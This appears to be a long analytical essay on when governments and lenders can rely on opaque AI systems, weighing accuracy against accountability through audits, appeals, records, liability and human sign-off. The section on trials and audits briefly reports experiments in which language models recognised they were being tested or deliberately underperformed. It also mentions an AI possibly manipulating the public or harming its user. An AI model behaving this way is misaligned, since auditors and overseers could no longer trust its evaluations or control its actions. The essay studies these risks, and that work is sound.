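Robbins's argument is stronger when a model's patterns don't match any human idea. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language the reader doesn't know. The translation may sound sensible, but she can't tell whether it is right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of doctors who work with AI and help them justify their decisions. Both papers could be right, since an explanation can help a doctor treat patients better on average and still be wrong about a particular patient.

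Lenders who followed Robbins's advice and used only hand-written rules would probably lose more accuracy than the usual gap on tabular data. That gap is between opaque systems and interpretable models that also learn from data, and his argument seems to exclude both.

### Judgements that no result can settle

In the 2025 paper, Robbins divides AI outputs into those that people can verify and those they can't. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, and the end of a chess game gives a fair idea of whether a strange move was good. But nothing can show that a hiring system picked the best candidate. The person hired may do well, but someone else might have done better, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a good employee.

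In cases such as hiring, Robbins argues, the reasons are what people need to evaluate. A hiring committee spends much of its time arguing about what should count. If a list of an algorithm's most important factors shows that it gave great weight to the number of publications, the committee will want to know why publications matter so much, which the list doesn't explain.

People can eventually measure some results of a climate plan, such as emissions and electricity prices, but not whether it struck the best balance between people alive today and people not yet born, or between cheap energy and a lower risk of disaster. *GCAM-Gym* settles those questions through the weights in its scoring rule, and skill at finding high-scoring plans can't show that those weights are right.

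This is a good reason to leave such judgements to people however capable AI becomes, because there is no agreed measure of who makes them better. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers might object that a very capable AI system could be better than people at finding them. But Lazar would reply that having the correct answer doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Citizens would also have no way to tell a system with excellent moral judgement from one that was merely persuasive.

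People can make these judgements themselves and still get help from AI. Robbins wrote mainly about systems that sort and rank, but current language models can also produce arguments about why something should count. A model's argument may not reflect what produced its answer. This matters less in a debate about values, because people can accept or reject the argument on its merits.

Having ministers approve the finished plan would not be enough, since many of the value judgements are in the scoring rule. A parliament that wanted to keep control would have to debate that rule before the search began. This is feasible because people write the rule and can explain it even when nobody can explain the search.

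### What explanations do to public acceptance

Evidence about public attitudes can't settle the moral question of whether people should accept a decision, because a clever press office can win support for an unfair policy and people may reject a fair one even after a careful explanation. Such evidence does help predict whether a policy will last.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power over them is rightful. He argues that good performance doesn't guarantee it. For example, social media gave people far more opportunity to publish and organise, yet many questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

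Buijsman cites research by Tyler, which found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities give explanations they can understand. People take such explanations as a sign that the authority is neutral and respects them. Much of Tyler's research is about the police and courts, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Buijsman also cites work by Lee and colleagues as evidence that people care about fair procedures when an algorithm decides, too.

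People may not need to know how the model works. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue that justifying decisions could be enough for the public to see them as legitimate, and would avoid the harms of full transparency. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental.

*Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, 2026) covers a report which found that the public want more insight into how governments use AI. But people can want more information without giving anything up, so the finding doesn't show how much benefit they would forgo to get it. A better test would offer them a choice, for example between a plan that cuts energy bills by £100 a year and comes with a full explanation, and one that cuts them by £150 but comes without one.

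Public acceptance also affects how much good a policy does, since a carbon price achieves little if angry voters soon get it repealed. If explanations make repeal less likely, even a government that cares only about results has a reason to give them, and a slightly worse plan that people understand could cut emissions more.

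## How can forgone benefits be weighed against accountability?

A government can weigh a forgone benefit against accountability in three main ways. It can count accountability as one benefit among others, insist on it unless the forgone benefit is very large, or insist on it whatever the benefit. The choice often determines whether an opaque system is acceptable. A realistic estimate of the benefit matters just as much, because a more accurate system can leave more people with wrong decisions than a less accurate one if they can't challenge its mistakes.

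### Three ways of weighing

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year with an interpretable model, and an opaque system would make fewer mistakes. Each mistake does about £3,000 of harm. To put a price on accountability, the agency might ask claimants how much money they would give up for decisions that somebody can explain. If the average answer is £40, accountability is worth £4 million a year, and the opaque system is worth adopting if it prevents more than 1,333 mistakes a year.

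An agency that treats accountability as a limit would set a much higher threshold, say 5,000 mistakes. If accountability has absolute priority, no number of mistakes is high enough.

| Mistakes the opaque system would prevent | Adding everything up | A limit that only a large benefit overrides | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,000 | Adopt | Refuse | Refuse |
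| 6,000 | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse |

Adding forgone benefits and accountability into one total makes the trade-off explicit, but the £40 value for accountability is hard to defend. Poor claimants can't afford to give up much money, so their answers would make accountability seem less valuable. If officials owe accountability to the whole community, it may also be a mistake to ask claimants to put a price on it.

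The limit resembles Lazar's view that only an overwhelming benefit can excuse power that people cannot check. Any bar is partly arbitrary, but it would make more sense for the agency to measure the benefit per claim than per year. A system that prevents 2 mistakes per 100 claims fails here because it prevents only 2,000 a year. In a country with ten times as many claims, it would prevent 20,000 and pass, although each claimant would gain and lose the same.

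*Interpretable machine learning* (2020) reports that in 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended against using AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can explain its decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble* quotes the committee as accepting this "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". A ministry would find it hard to argue its way out of such a rule. But the rule would also block an opaque diagnostic tool that saved thousands of lives, and the patients who died without it would be far worse off than if they had been treated without an explanation.

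Adding everything up gives no answer yet for the climate plan, because nobody has a reliable figure for its benefit. The plan fails under the other two methods for now, unless a readable schedule and a public scoring rule are enough of an explanation.

### When appeals change the result

The agency's comparison so far counts only the mistakes each system makes at first. Some claimants will appeal, and they may do better if they know why the agency refused them. In this invented example, the interpretable model makes more mistakes but ends up with fewer:

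| | Interpretable model | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions at first | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share corrected on appeal | 30% | 5% |
| Number corrected | 3,000 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions left | 7,000 | 7,600 |

The opaque system does better only if

8,000 × (1 − share corrected) < 7,000

which means that appeals must correct more than 12.5% of its mistakes. At 5%, a ban on the opaque system has no opportunity cost, since the permitted method gives the better final result. Corrected mistakes count as results, so the agency should not also include them in the £4 million it assigns to accountability.

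The example depends on the assumption that explanations make appeals much more successful. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses policy submissions from Microsoft and other organisations, and finds that these organisations treat an explanation as necessary for contesting a decision. The submissions are evidence of what the organisations believe, but they don't measure how many mistakes explanations help correct.

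*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that post hoc explanations correct many wrong decisions. Suppose a claimant lives with her brother, who works nights and can't look after her. After her claim is refused, an explanation shows that the system counts living with a relative against claimants. Even if she is right that the system handles such cases badly, she has shown only that it makes mistakes about some people like her, as almost every model does. The refusal of her claim might still be correct for other reasons.

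People can also win appeals without an explanation of the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that mistakes sometimes come from outside the model's logic. If a clerk typed 5 hours of care instead of 15, the claimant needs to see her data, and the agency can show it to her even if the system is opaque. The paper also notes that knowing how uncertain the model was can help an appeal.

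An agency could use that uncertainty to choose which decisions to recheck, without waiting for appeals. Suppose staff recheck the opaque system's 6,000 most uncertain decisions and find that 20% are wrong. Correcting those 1,200 mistakes, 15% of the total, leaves 6,800. That is fewer than the interpretable model's 7,000, though staff could recheck that model's most uncertain decisions too.

Correcting 30% of mistakes through appeals is also harder than it looks, because nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. If half of the interpretable model's 10,000 mistakes are wrongful approvals, appeals have to correct 3,000 of the 5,000 wrongful refusals, or 60%. Some appeals will also overturn correct decisions. To find out which system leaves fewer mistakes, an agency would have to try both and recheck a random sample of final decisions.

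### Simple models or targeted audits

A regulator can also look for mistakes without relying on appeals. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to regulate a lender whose aims differ from the regulator's. The regulator can allow only simple models that it can read in full, or it can allow a complex model and audit a short formula that summarizes how the model's scores relate to a few variables. In the second case, the regulator sets the weights in the formula and the lender decides everything else.

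They give the example of borrowers who have a credit line secured on their home. These borrowers tend to be reliable in good times but riskier in a recession. The lender cares about the average, while the regulator worries about recessions and wants the credit line to count only as a warning sign. If the audit covers past defaults, on which the two agree, the lender can still treat the credit line as it likes. If it covers the credit line, the lender and regulator no longer disagree about anything important. The audit should therefore target the variables that the two sides would use differently, even if other variables affect the scores more.

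The paper proves that the regulator should allow complex models if

disagreement the audit can't capture < part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't capture

with both sides measured as average squared errors. If the lender and the regulator disagree about one variable out of 500, an audit of five variables can deal with it, while a simple model with five variables would ignore the other 495. But if they disagree about nearly everything, a short audit will miss most of the disagreement, and the simple model may be better.

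Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. The regulator wanted a smaller difference in scores between ethnic minorities and the majority. The complex model combined many decision trees, and the simple one was a formula with five variables. Applicants got a loan if their predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

| What the lender uses | Majority's lead in approval rate | Average squared error (lower is better) |
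|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no audit | 4.5 percentage points | 0.093 |
| Simple model chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 point | 0.114 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.103 |

With a targeted audit, the complex model was more accurate than either simple model and approved both groups at almost the same rate. The audit still reduced accuracy, but by less than half as much as the regulator's simple model did. However, the majority's lead in average score was 4.0 points with the targeted audit, compared with 3.5 with the regulator's simple model, which could matter if scores also determine interest rates.

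In another test, the regulator worried about a recession. A complex model with a targeted audit again suited the regulator better than a simple model. It also suited the lender better than the simple model the regulator would have chosen, but the published errors imply that the lender would have preferred a simple model it chose itself.

The results probably overstate how much is lost by using interpretable models, because a formula with five variables is a weak baseline. The more flexible GAMs often come much closer to the best opaque models. The analysis also assumes that the regulator knows what the data show and where its aims differ from the lender's. A regulator that doesn't suspect a problem with home credit lines won't audit them. A refused applicant also learns nothing about her own case, even from a perfect audit.

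Audits can backfire, too. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm that can choose how explainable to make its algorithm. Explainability helps the firm find and fix misconduct, but it may also help auditors prove it. The firm's expected fine is

chance of misconduct × chance of an audit × chance the audit proves it × fine

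Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of €10 million if auditors prove misconduct. If they prove it 80% of the time in a clear system and 20% in an opaque one, the expected fine is €400,000 for the clear system and €100,000 for the opaque one. The firm will prefer the opaque system unless the clear one prevents enough misconduct. If the clear system cut the chance of misconduct to 2%, its expected fine would fall to €80,000, and the firm might choose it. Where audits encourage opacity, Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all.

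Cofone and Strandburg propose a compromise between always requiring an explanation and never requiring one. If a system's errors fall much more heavily on one group, or go mostly in one direction, the law would presume that the public should learn more about the system, and the decision-maker would have to argue otherwise. Error rates are a practical trigger because publishing them reveals no trade secrets and doesn't help anyone game the system. The approach works only where someone can identify the errors, which is much easier for loans than for climate policy.

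### Compulsory or optional explanations

Competition might give companies a reason to explain their decisions without a law. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two competing companies whose customers care about price, quality and explanations. A regulator sets a level of explanation, from none to full, which both companies must provide if the rule is compulsory. If the rule is optional, each company can provide either that level or no explanation. The regulator tries to maximize total welfare, which is the companies' profits plus the customers' benefits.

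The compulsory rule does at least as well as the optional one if the regulator chooses the best level for each. It adds nothing when customers care much more about quality than about explanations.

In the model, requiring full explanations can hurt everyone, even if they cost nothing to produce. Suppose one of two lenders lists the factors behind each decision, and the other shows what would have changed the decision. As long as both explanations are incomplete, some customers prefer one lender and some prefer the other. Once both lenders explain everything, customers no longer have that reason to choose between them, so the lenders compete on price until they lose money and leave the market.

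In another version of the model, both companies use the same method of explanation, and too high a compulsory level of explanation leaves no stable outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a reason against full explanations, but a model with no stable outcome doesn't predict that anyone will be harmed.

The model treats an explanation as a product feature. It assumes that explaining decisions doesn't reduce accuracy, help people game the system or give away trade secrets. Every customer buys from one of the two companies, so the model leaves out people who are refused a loan and need to know why. We may learn something from the results about how shops should explain their recommendations, but they are a poor guide for a welfare agency, because a claimant can't switch to a rival agency with better explanations.

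### Handing over some decisions but not others

People often rely on experts whose aims differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is rational to rely on an AI system whose aims differ from the user's. In its analysis, the answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and its "reach", the options and problems it has access to.

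They prove that handing over every possible decision requires nearly perfect agreement. If the user learned exactly what the system believes and wants, she would have to adopt its preferences. To hand over a particular kind of decision, she only has to expect the system to get better results than she would on the problems likely to come up.

In one example, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take the result or leave it closed and get nothing. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed. Bob can find out one amount that isn't in the box, but he worries less than Alice does about large losses. He opens the box if he learns that it doesn't hold −$400, as Alice would. He also opens it if he learns that it doesn't hold $25, although the remaining amounts average −$25.

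Alice gets about $23 on average if Bob decides and nothing if she decides herself. She would get about $29 if Bob shared her values, so his different values cost her $6. His information is worth more than that, so she should let him decide if he charges less than $23. Herrmann and colleagues have him charge $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. This seems to be a mistake, since she would lose about $27 each time. Their scoring method gives credit for avoided losses, and deducting the fee from every amount in the box makes those losses look larger.

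Being able to consider more options can help or hurt. An AI system might test thousands of carbon price schedules that a ministry's staff would never get to. It might also find options that people don't want it to have, such as manipulating the public.

The theory suggests that a ministry could let an AI system look for the cheapest way to meet a target without letting it set the target. However, applying the theory requires a reasonable estimate of the system's accuracy and aims. Herrmann and colleagues note that users can learn these by trial and error when the stakes are low, but are less able to as the stakes rise. They also assume that both sides have consistent beliefs and preferences, which neither people nor current AI systems always have. Only results count under the theory, so accountability has to be weighed separately.

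*Friend or Foe* (2025) makes the more pessimistic assumption that the AI might want to harm its user. In the paper's medical example, the user decides which facts about a heart patient to give the AI before it advises on an operation. The user limits the possible damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion, but a friendly AI may then give less useful advice.

Delegation doesn't have to be permanent either. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that mistakes by AI agents tend to cluster. In records of coding agents and other multi-step tasks, they predicted new incidents better when they took account of earlier ones. In simulations, a policy that moved control back and forth between a person and the AI did better than leaving either in charge throughout. But Yan and colleagues assume the supervisor notices mistakes promptly. A ministry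 might not discover a mistake in a climate plan for 20 years, so it would have no early warning that it should take back control.

### Harms that nobody sees

A sum of costs and benefits treats all harms alike, but people notice some much more than others. Drug regulators have long faced this problem. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, so anyone could see what harm approval would have done.

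Delaying a good drug can kill people, but nobody can say which patients would have lived. When the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, people expected it to save thousands of lives a year. If they were right, thousands had probably died for each year of avoidable delay, but their families had no reason to blame the regulator. An official who fears criticism will therefore tend to be too cautious. AIDS activists changed this in the 1980s by drawing public attention to the patients waiting for drugs. They protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency sped up its approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

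Officials who decide whether to permit an AI system may face more pressure over harm it causes than over harm it would have prevented. Parents wrongly flagged by a child-protection tool can go to a newspaper, but if a county refuses the tool and more children are injured, nobody can tell which injuries it would have prevented. One remedy is to publish estimates of the harm from both permitting and refusing a system.

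The comparison with drugs has a limit, because the harm an opaque system causes can go unnoticed. A claimant may never learn that the system made a mistake about her. Regulators could then be too lenient with a system already in use and too strict with a new one.

### The same error everywhere

A total count of mistakes also doesn't show how they are distributed among people. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same three lenders. If each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them and the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, there are 3,000 wrongful refusals, but only about 10 people are refused by all three, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

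Now suppose all three lenders switch to the same opaque model, which wrongly refuses only 5%. Wrongful refusals fall by half, to 1,500, but the same 500 people are refused by every lender, so 50 times as many people end up with no loan. In practice the difference would be smaller, since human lenders often share the same prejudices.

An interpretable model would also repeat its mistakes if every lender used it. But somebody might spot the faulty rule by reading the model, while a fault in an opaque one may show up only after many people have complained. Common use does have one advantage, since a single correction can fix the problem everywhere.

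The same applies to climate plans. If 50 governments write their own, the others can learn from one country's failure. If all 50 use the same AI system and it relies on a faulty simulator, they may all make the same mistake at once, leaving no different policy for comparison.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

When a decision is irreversible, waiting can be better even if going ahead has a positive expected value. Suppose an AI recommends flooding a valley for a hydroelectric dam. The dam has a 60% chance of bringing a net benefit of £10 billion and a 40% chance of doing £10 billion of harm. Another year of study would cost £0.5 billion and show which outcome to expect.

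build now = 0.6 × £10 billion − 0.4 × £10 billion = £2 billion

study first = 0.6 × £10 billion − £0.5 billion = £5.5 billion

Building the dam now has an expected gain of £2 billion, which is £3.5 billion less than studying first. If the government could remove a bad dam after a year, at a total cost of £1 billion, building now would be worth 0.6 × £10 billion − 0.4 × £1 billion = £5.6 billion, slightly more than studying first.

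This supports restricting opaque systems when their mistakes are permanent, but only if a delay is expected to reveal something useful. Refusing to use a system can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die while a hospital reviews a tool, and carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the air for centuries. The dam calculation would change considerably if waiting meant burning coal for another year.

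### How much weight an opaque adviser deserves

If an agency permits an opaque system to give advice, its staff still have to decide how much weight to give that advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) begins with the view that people should replace their own judgment with that of a more reliable system. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, the doctor will usually make her decisions less accurate by mixing her opinion with the AI's.

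Lange rejects this view. A good record can make a system look infallible, and an opaque system gives few signs that it is going wrong. It doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a struggling human expert might. A doctor who stops thinking about the evidence may also lose the skill she needs to catch the system's mistakes.

He proposes instead that people should treat the advice as strong evidence, to be combined with what they already know. They should normally defer to a system with a proven record, but hold back in any of four situations:

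- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system, as when a scanner tested on adults examines a child.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider, such as a recent injury that could explain a shadow on an X-ray.

The last exception is the easiest to abuse, because people tend to overrate what they know. The New York judges who overrode an algorithm mostly did worse than it would have. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 900 right. If a doctor overrules 100 of them, and the AI was right about 60 of those, the number of correct diagnoses falls to 880. Overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor chooses. A hospital can check this from its records and tell doctors which of their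 reasons for disagreeing turn out to be good.

Lange thinks few current systems have earned this kind of deference. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results. An AI system that writes climate policy has no such record, so officials have no reason to defer to it by default. They can still treat its plan as a suggestion and look for evidence that supports it. Even if the system had a long record of accurate forecasts, that would justify deferring to it only about the effects of a carbon price, not about whether those effects were worth the cost.

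## Can a decision be accountable if nobody can explain the model?

A decision can often be accountable even if nobody can explain the model behind it, because reviewers may not need to follow the model's calculations to tell whether the decision was good, lawful and honestly made. How well this works depends mainly on whether anyone can test the result. Checking a mathematical proof makes an explanation of the model unnecessary, but no single substitute for an explanation is enough for a climate policy, so a government would have to combine several.

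### Checking the output

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It released the proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of that proof also passed computer checks, according to the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

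A proof checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a neural network wrote the lines, so a mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can run it herself. She still has to read the theorem and its definitions, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different claim. Most of the work is translating the proof into formal language, which took about a day for the local smoothing conjecture.

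Laboratory tests do a similar job for proteins. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. At that rate a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one that binds, and it doesn't need to know why the other eight failed. The failed designs stay in the laboratory, whereas an 11% success rate would be disastrous for a system that prescribed drugs. The test shows only that a protein binds, and it would take a clinical trial to find out whether the protein helps patients.

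Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that people can delegate a task without trusting whoever does it if the result is easy to verify. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. Both concerns apply to a climate plan, because its results are hard to verify and its emissions are hard to reverse.

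### Trials and performance audits

When nobody can check each result, outsiders can still check a large number of them. A randomised trial such as MASAI shows whether patients do better on average with an opaque tool, but it says much less about rare harms. A useful rule of thumb, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without any harm

If a tool injures none of 3,000 patients, the true injury rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a national programme that used it on a million people might injure 1,000 of them. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients had a certain condition, the injury rate among people with that condition could be as high as 5%.

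Trials are also slow. MASAI took nearly five years to produce its final results, long enough for a developer to replace the software several times. Audits of a tool already in use are quicker and can show that it is getting worse, but only if the auditors can find out what happened in the cases it decided.

Auditors may also disagree about what to measure. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes the case of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county was unusually open about the tool and paid for outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a county-commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, which staff had offset because they mistrusted the scores. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against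 the poor. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because some concern the scores and others the final decisions, and bias against poor families is not the same as bias against Black families. But they don't give parents a clear answer about whether the tool is fair.

Advanced AI systems create a further problem, because they may behave differently during an audit. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested, or did worse on purpose. A program that scores mammograms is unlikely to do this, but an AI agent that writes policy might. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, interviewed 25 experts for its report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report lists audits before release, monitoring and the investigation of incidents among the methods that the safety of advanced AI depends on.

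### Records of the whole decision

Many faults in automated decisions arise outside the model, in the reasons for buying it, the data people enter or the way staff use its output. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore proposes keeping records of the whole process. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether officials followed a proper process, not whether the decision was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones and not leave the decision entirely to someone else. A court can check much of this without an explanation of the model.

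Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For an agency that awards disability benefits, the records might look like this:

| Stage | What the agency records | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted the system and what risks it expected | Whether the purpose was lawful and the agency took the risks seriously |
| Building the model | Where the data came from and how the designers measured "need" | Whether the data left out certain claimants |
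| Making decisions | The facts entered, the score, and what the official saw and did | Whether the facts were correct and the official considered the case |
| Investigation | Audits, complaints and corrections | Whether the agency fixed the faults it knew about |

The records have to show what staff did, which often differs from the procedure in the manual. If the manual requires a careful review but the log shows that an official confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, a court can infer that the official did not review them carefully. Cobbe and colleagues note that organisations often fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter.

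Even complete records won't show why the network gave one fact more weight than another, and incomplete ones can make the wrong person look responsible. Records also cost money to store, and a reviewer may not find the important page among millions. Privacy is probably a bigger concern. A detailed log of disability claims would be harmful if it leaked, and the police might want to see it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend recording what a particular court, regulator or auditor is likely to need, rather than everything.

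This approach suits the climate plan fairly well. A ministry could keep the exact version of the simulator, the scoring rule, every plan the search tried and the name of anyone who changed the weights. *GCAM-Gym* traced its impossible temperatures to a faulty check by investigating the simulator, without having to explain any of the search methods.

### Liability without an explanation

The law can also impose strict liability, under which a defendant who caused an injury has to pay compensation even if it wasn't careless. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that this makes the defendant's explanation irrelevant to whether it is liable. The paper's example is American product liability law, which puts the burden of testing products on manufacturers because consumers lack the resources and expertise to do it.

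For an opaque medical tool that injures one patient in 10,000, with average compensation of £500,000:

expected compensation per patient = £500,000 ÷ 10,000 = £50

A company that earns £80 per patient can pay this and keep selling the tool, but one that earns £30 will have to make the tool safer, raise the price or withdraw it. Liability can therefore remove dangerous tools from the market even if no regulator understands them, but it can also remove useful ones. If the tool is worth £200 to each patient but the company can charge only £30, patients lose a tool whose benefits far exceed its harms.

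Someone still has to prove that the tool caused the injury. This is easy if a surgical robot cuts an artery, but much harder if a scanner misses a tumour that a doctor might have missed too. It is close to impossible for a climate policy, because no court could work out how much of a flood in 2060 was due to one schedule of carbon prices rather than another. The ministers responsible would also have left office long before then.

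American discrimination law has something like the trigger that Cofone and Strandburg propose. In cases about jobs, housing and jury selection, a decision-maker may have to explain itself if statistics show that its process disproportionately excludes one race or sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think people generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when finding a mistake would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. Explanations also take time. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because explaining would leave them time for fewer patients.

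### Justifying the decision instead

Under two proposals, both with authors at Oxford, people would justify an AI system's decisions without explaining how it reached them. Babic and colleagues imagine that an opaque system has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A post hoc explanation would give him a formula that roughly imitates the system. A justification would compare him with the patients ahead of him on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long each would live afterwards.

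A justification of this kind is useful because it can fail. Babic and colleagues describe a queue in which 50 older White patients in poor health all come before 50 younger Black patients in good health. It's hard to think of a medical reason for that order. The hospital would have to change the queue or defend it publicly, and either way people could challenge what it said.

However, a clever official can find a respectable reason for almost any single decision. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, notices that it is treating few Black patients, and switches to treating the poorest first. Either rule might be defensible, but the switch needs its own justification. Outsiders would notice it only if they could compare many decisions, so justification works best together with good records. Showing that the system ignored Tom's race also requires an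 audit, because a sensible medical reason for his place doesn't rule out a racist one.

Babic and colleagues don't think software should write the justifications, so the main cost is paying staff to write them. An agency that spent an hour justifying its decision on each of 100,000 claims a year would need about 60 full-time staff. If it wrote justifications only on request, and 5% of claimants asked, it would need about three. Babic and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for many ordinary decisions, though they think people have a stronger claim to a justification when the decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care.

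Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole by saying publicly what it is for, why it pursues one measure of success and not another, how well it works, and who gains and loses from it. Her main example is the formula that set England's exam grades in 2020. A pupil told that a higher class ranking would have raised her grade would have learned nothing about the unfairness between schools. But the government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could see which schools had suffered as a result. Protests followed, and both the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts.

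The exam case is good evidence that people can hold a government to account by arguing about its aims. It's weaker evidence about opaque AI, because the formula was readable and, as Pamuk acknowledges, didn't use machine learning.

Pamuk thinks that experts in Allegheny County had plenty of information, but that officials never defended their choices in a forum that reached the families most affected. In such a forum, officials might have had to say how many needless investigations they would accept to prevent one serious injury. Technical detail about the model can't settle that question. Justifying the system as a whole would reduce accuracy little, since the county could keep using the same model, but a parent still wouldn't learn whether the county was wrong about her.

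### Why a good result is not enough

The main objection to relying on results and justifications is that a good outcome doesn't show that anyone used power properly. Lazar makes this point with his example of a wise dictator, but it also applies to smaller cases. A hospital manager who takes a bribe to move a patient up the kidney queue has abused his position even if that patient needs the kidney most.

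Even Babic and colleagues accept that the way someone reached a decision sometimes matters. They think an appeals court is right to ignore a judge's private motives, but they make an exception for evidence of a bribe.

But an investigator can find a bribe without an explanation of the model, because a secure log can show who could change the queue, who did change it and whether they had permission. The objection is therefore a better reason to require records and proper authorisation alongside a justification than to demand an account of every calculation. A log can't reveal unintended bias, so outsiders also have to compare results between groups.

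### Human sign-off

Requiring a person to approve each AI recommendation gives outsiders a named official to question, but it is doubtful that this improves the decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). At these rates, a website checking 10,000 reviews would make 400 more mistakes if people made the final decisions with the AI's help than if the AI decided alone.

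Adding a person usually made the results worse where the AI was better than people, but where people were better, the combination did better than either alone. Combinations also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear when the studies from 2022 and 2023 were taken alone, which raised the possibility that it would fade as AI improved.

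It hasn't faded so far. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's October update, covers far more experiments. In 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, so a typical person with AI outperformed roughly 70% of those without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

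*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) suggests that the form of cooperation makes a large difference. People who could work interactively with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone, and they gained even on problems the AI could not solve by itself. In a separate dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing in the cases the AI got wrong. Sign-off is usually more like receiving advice, yet the person signing off is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

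People may also need feedback on how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review. Humans and AI working together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse when participants received explanations without feedback. The pattern is tentative, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it holds, officials who approve climate plans would be at a disadvantage, because they would wait decades for feedback.

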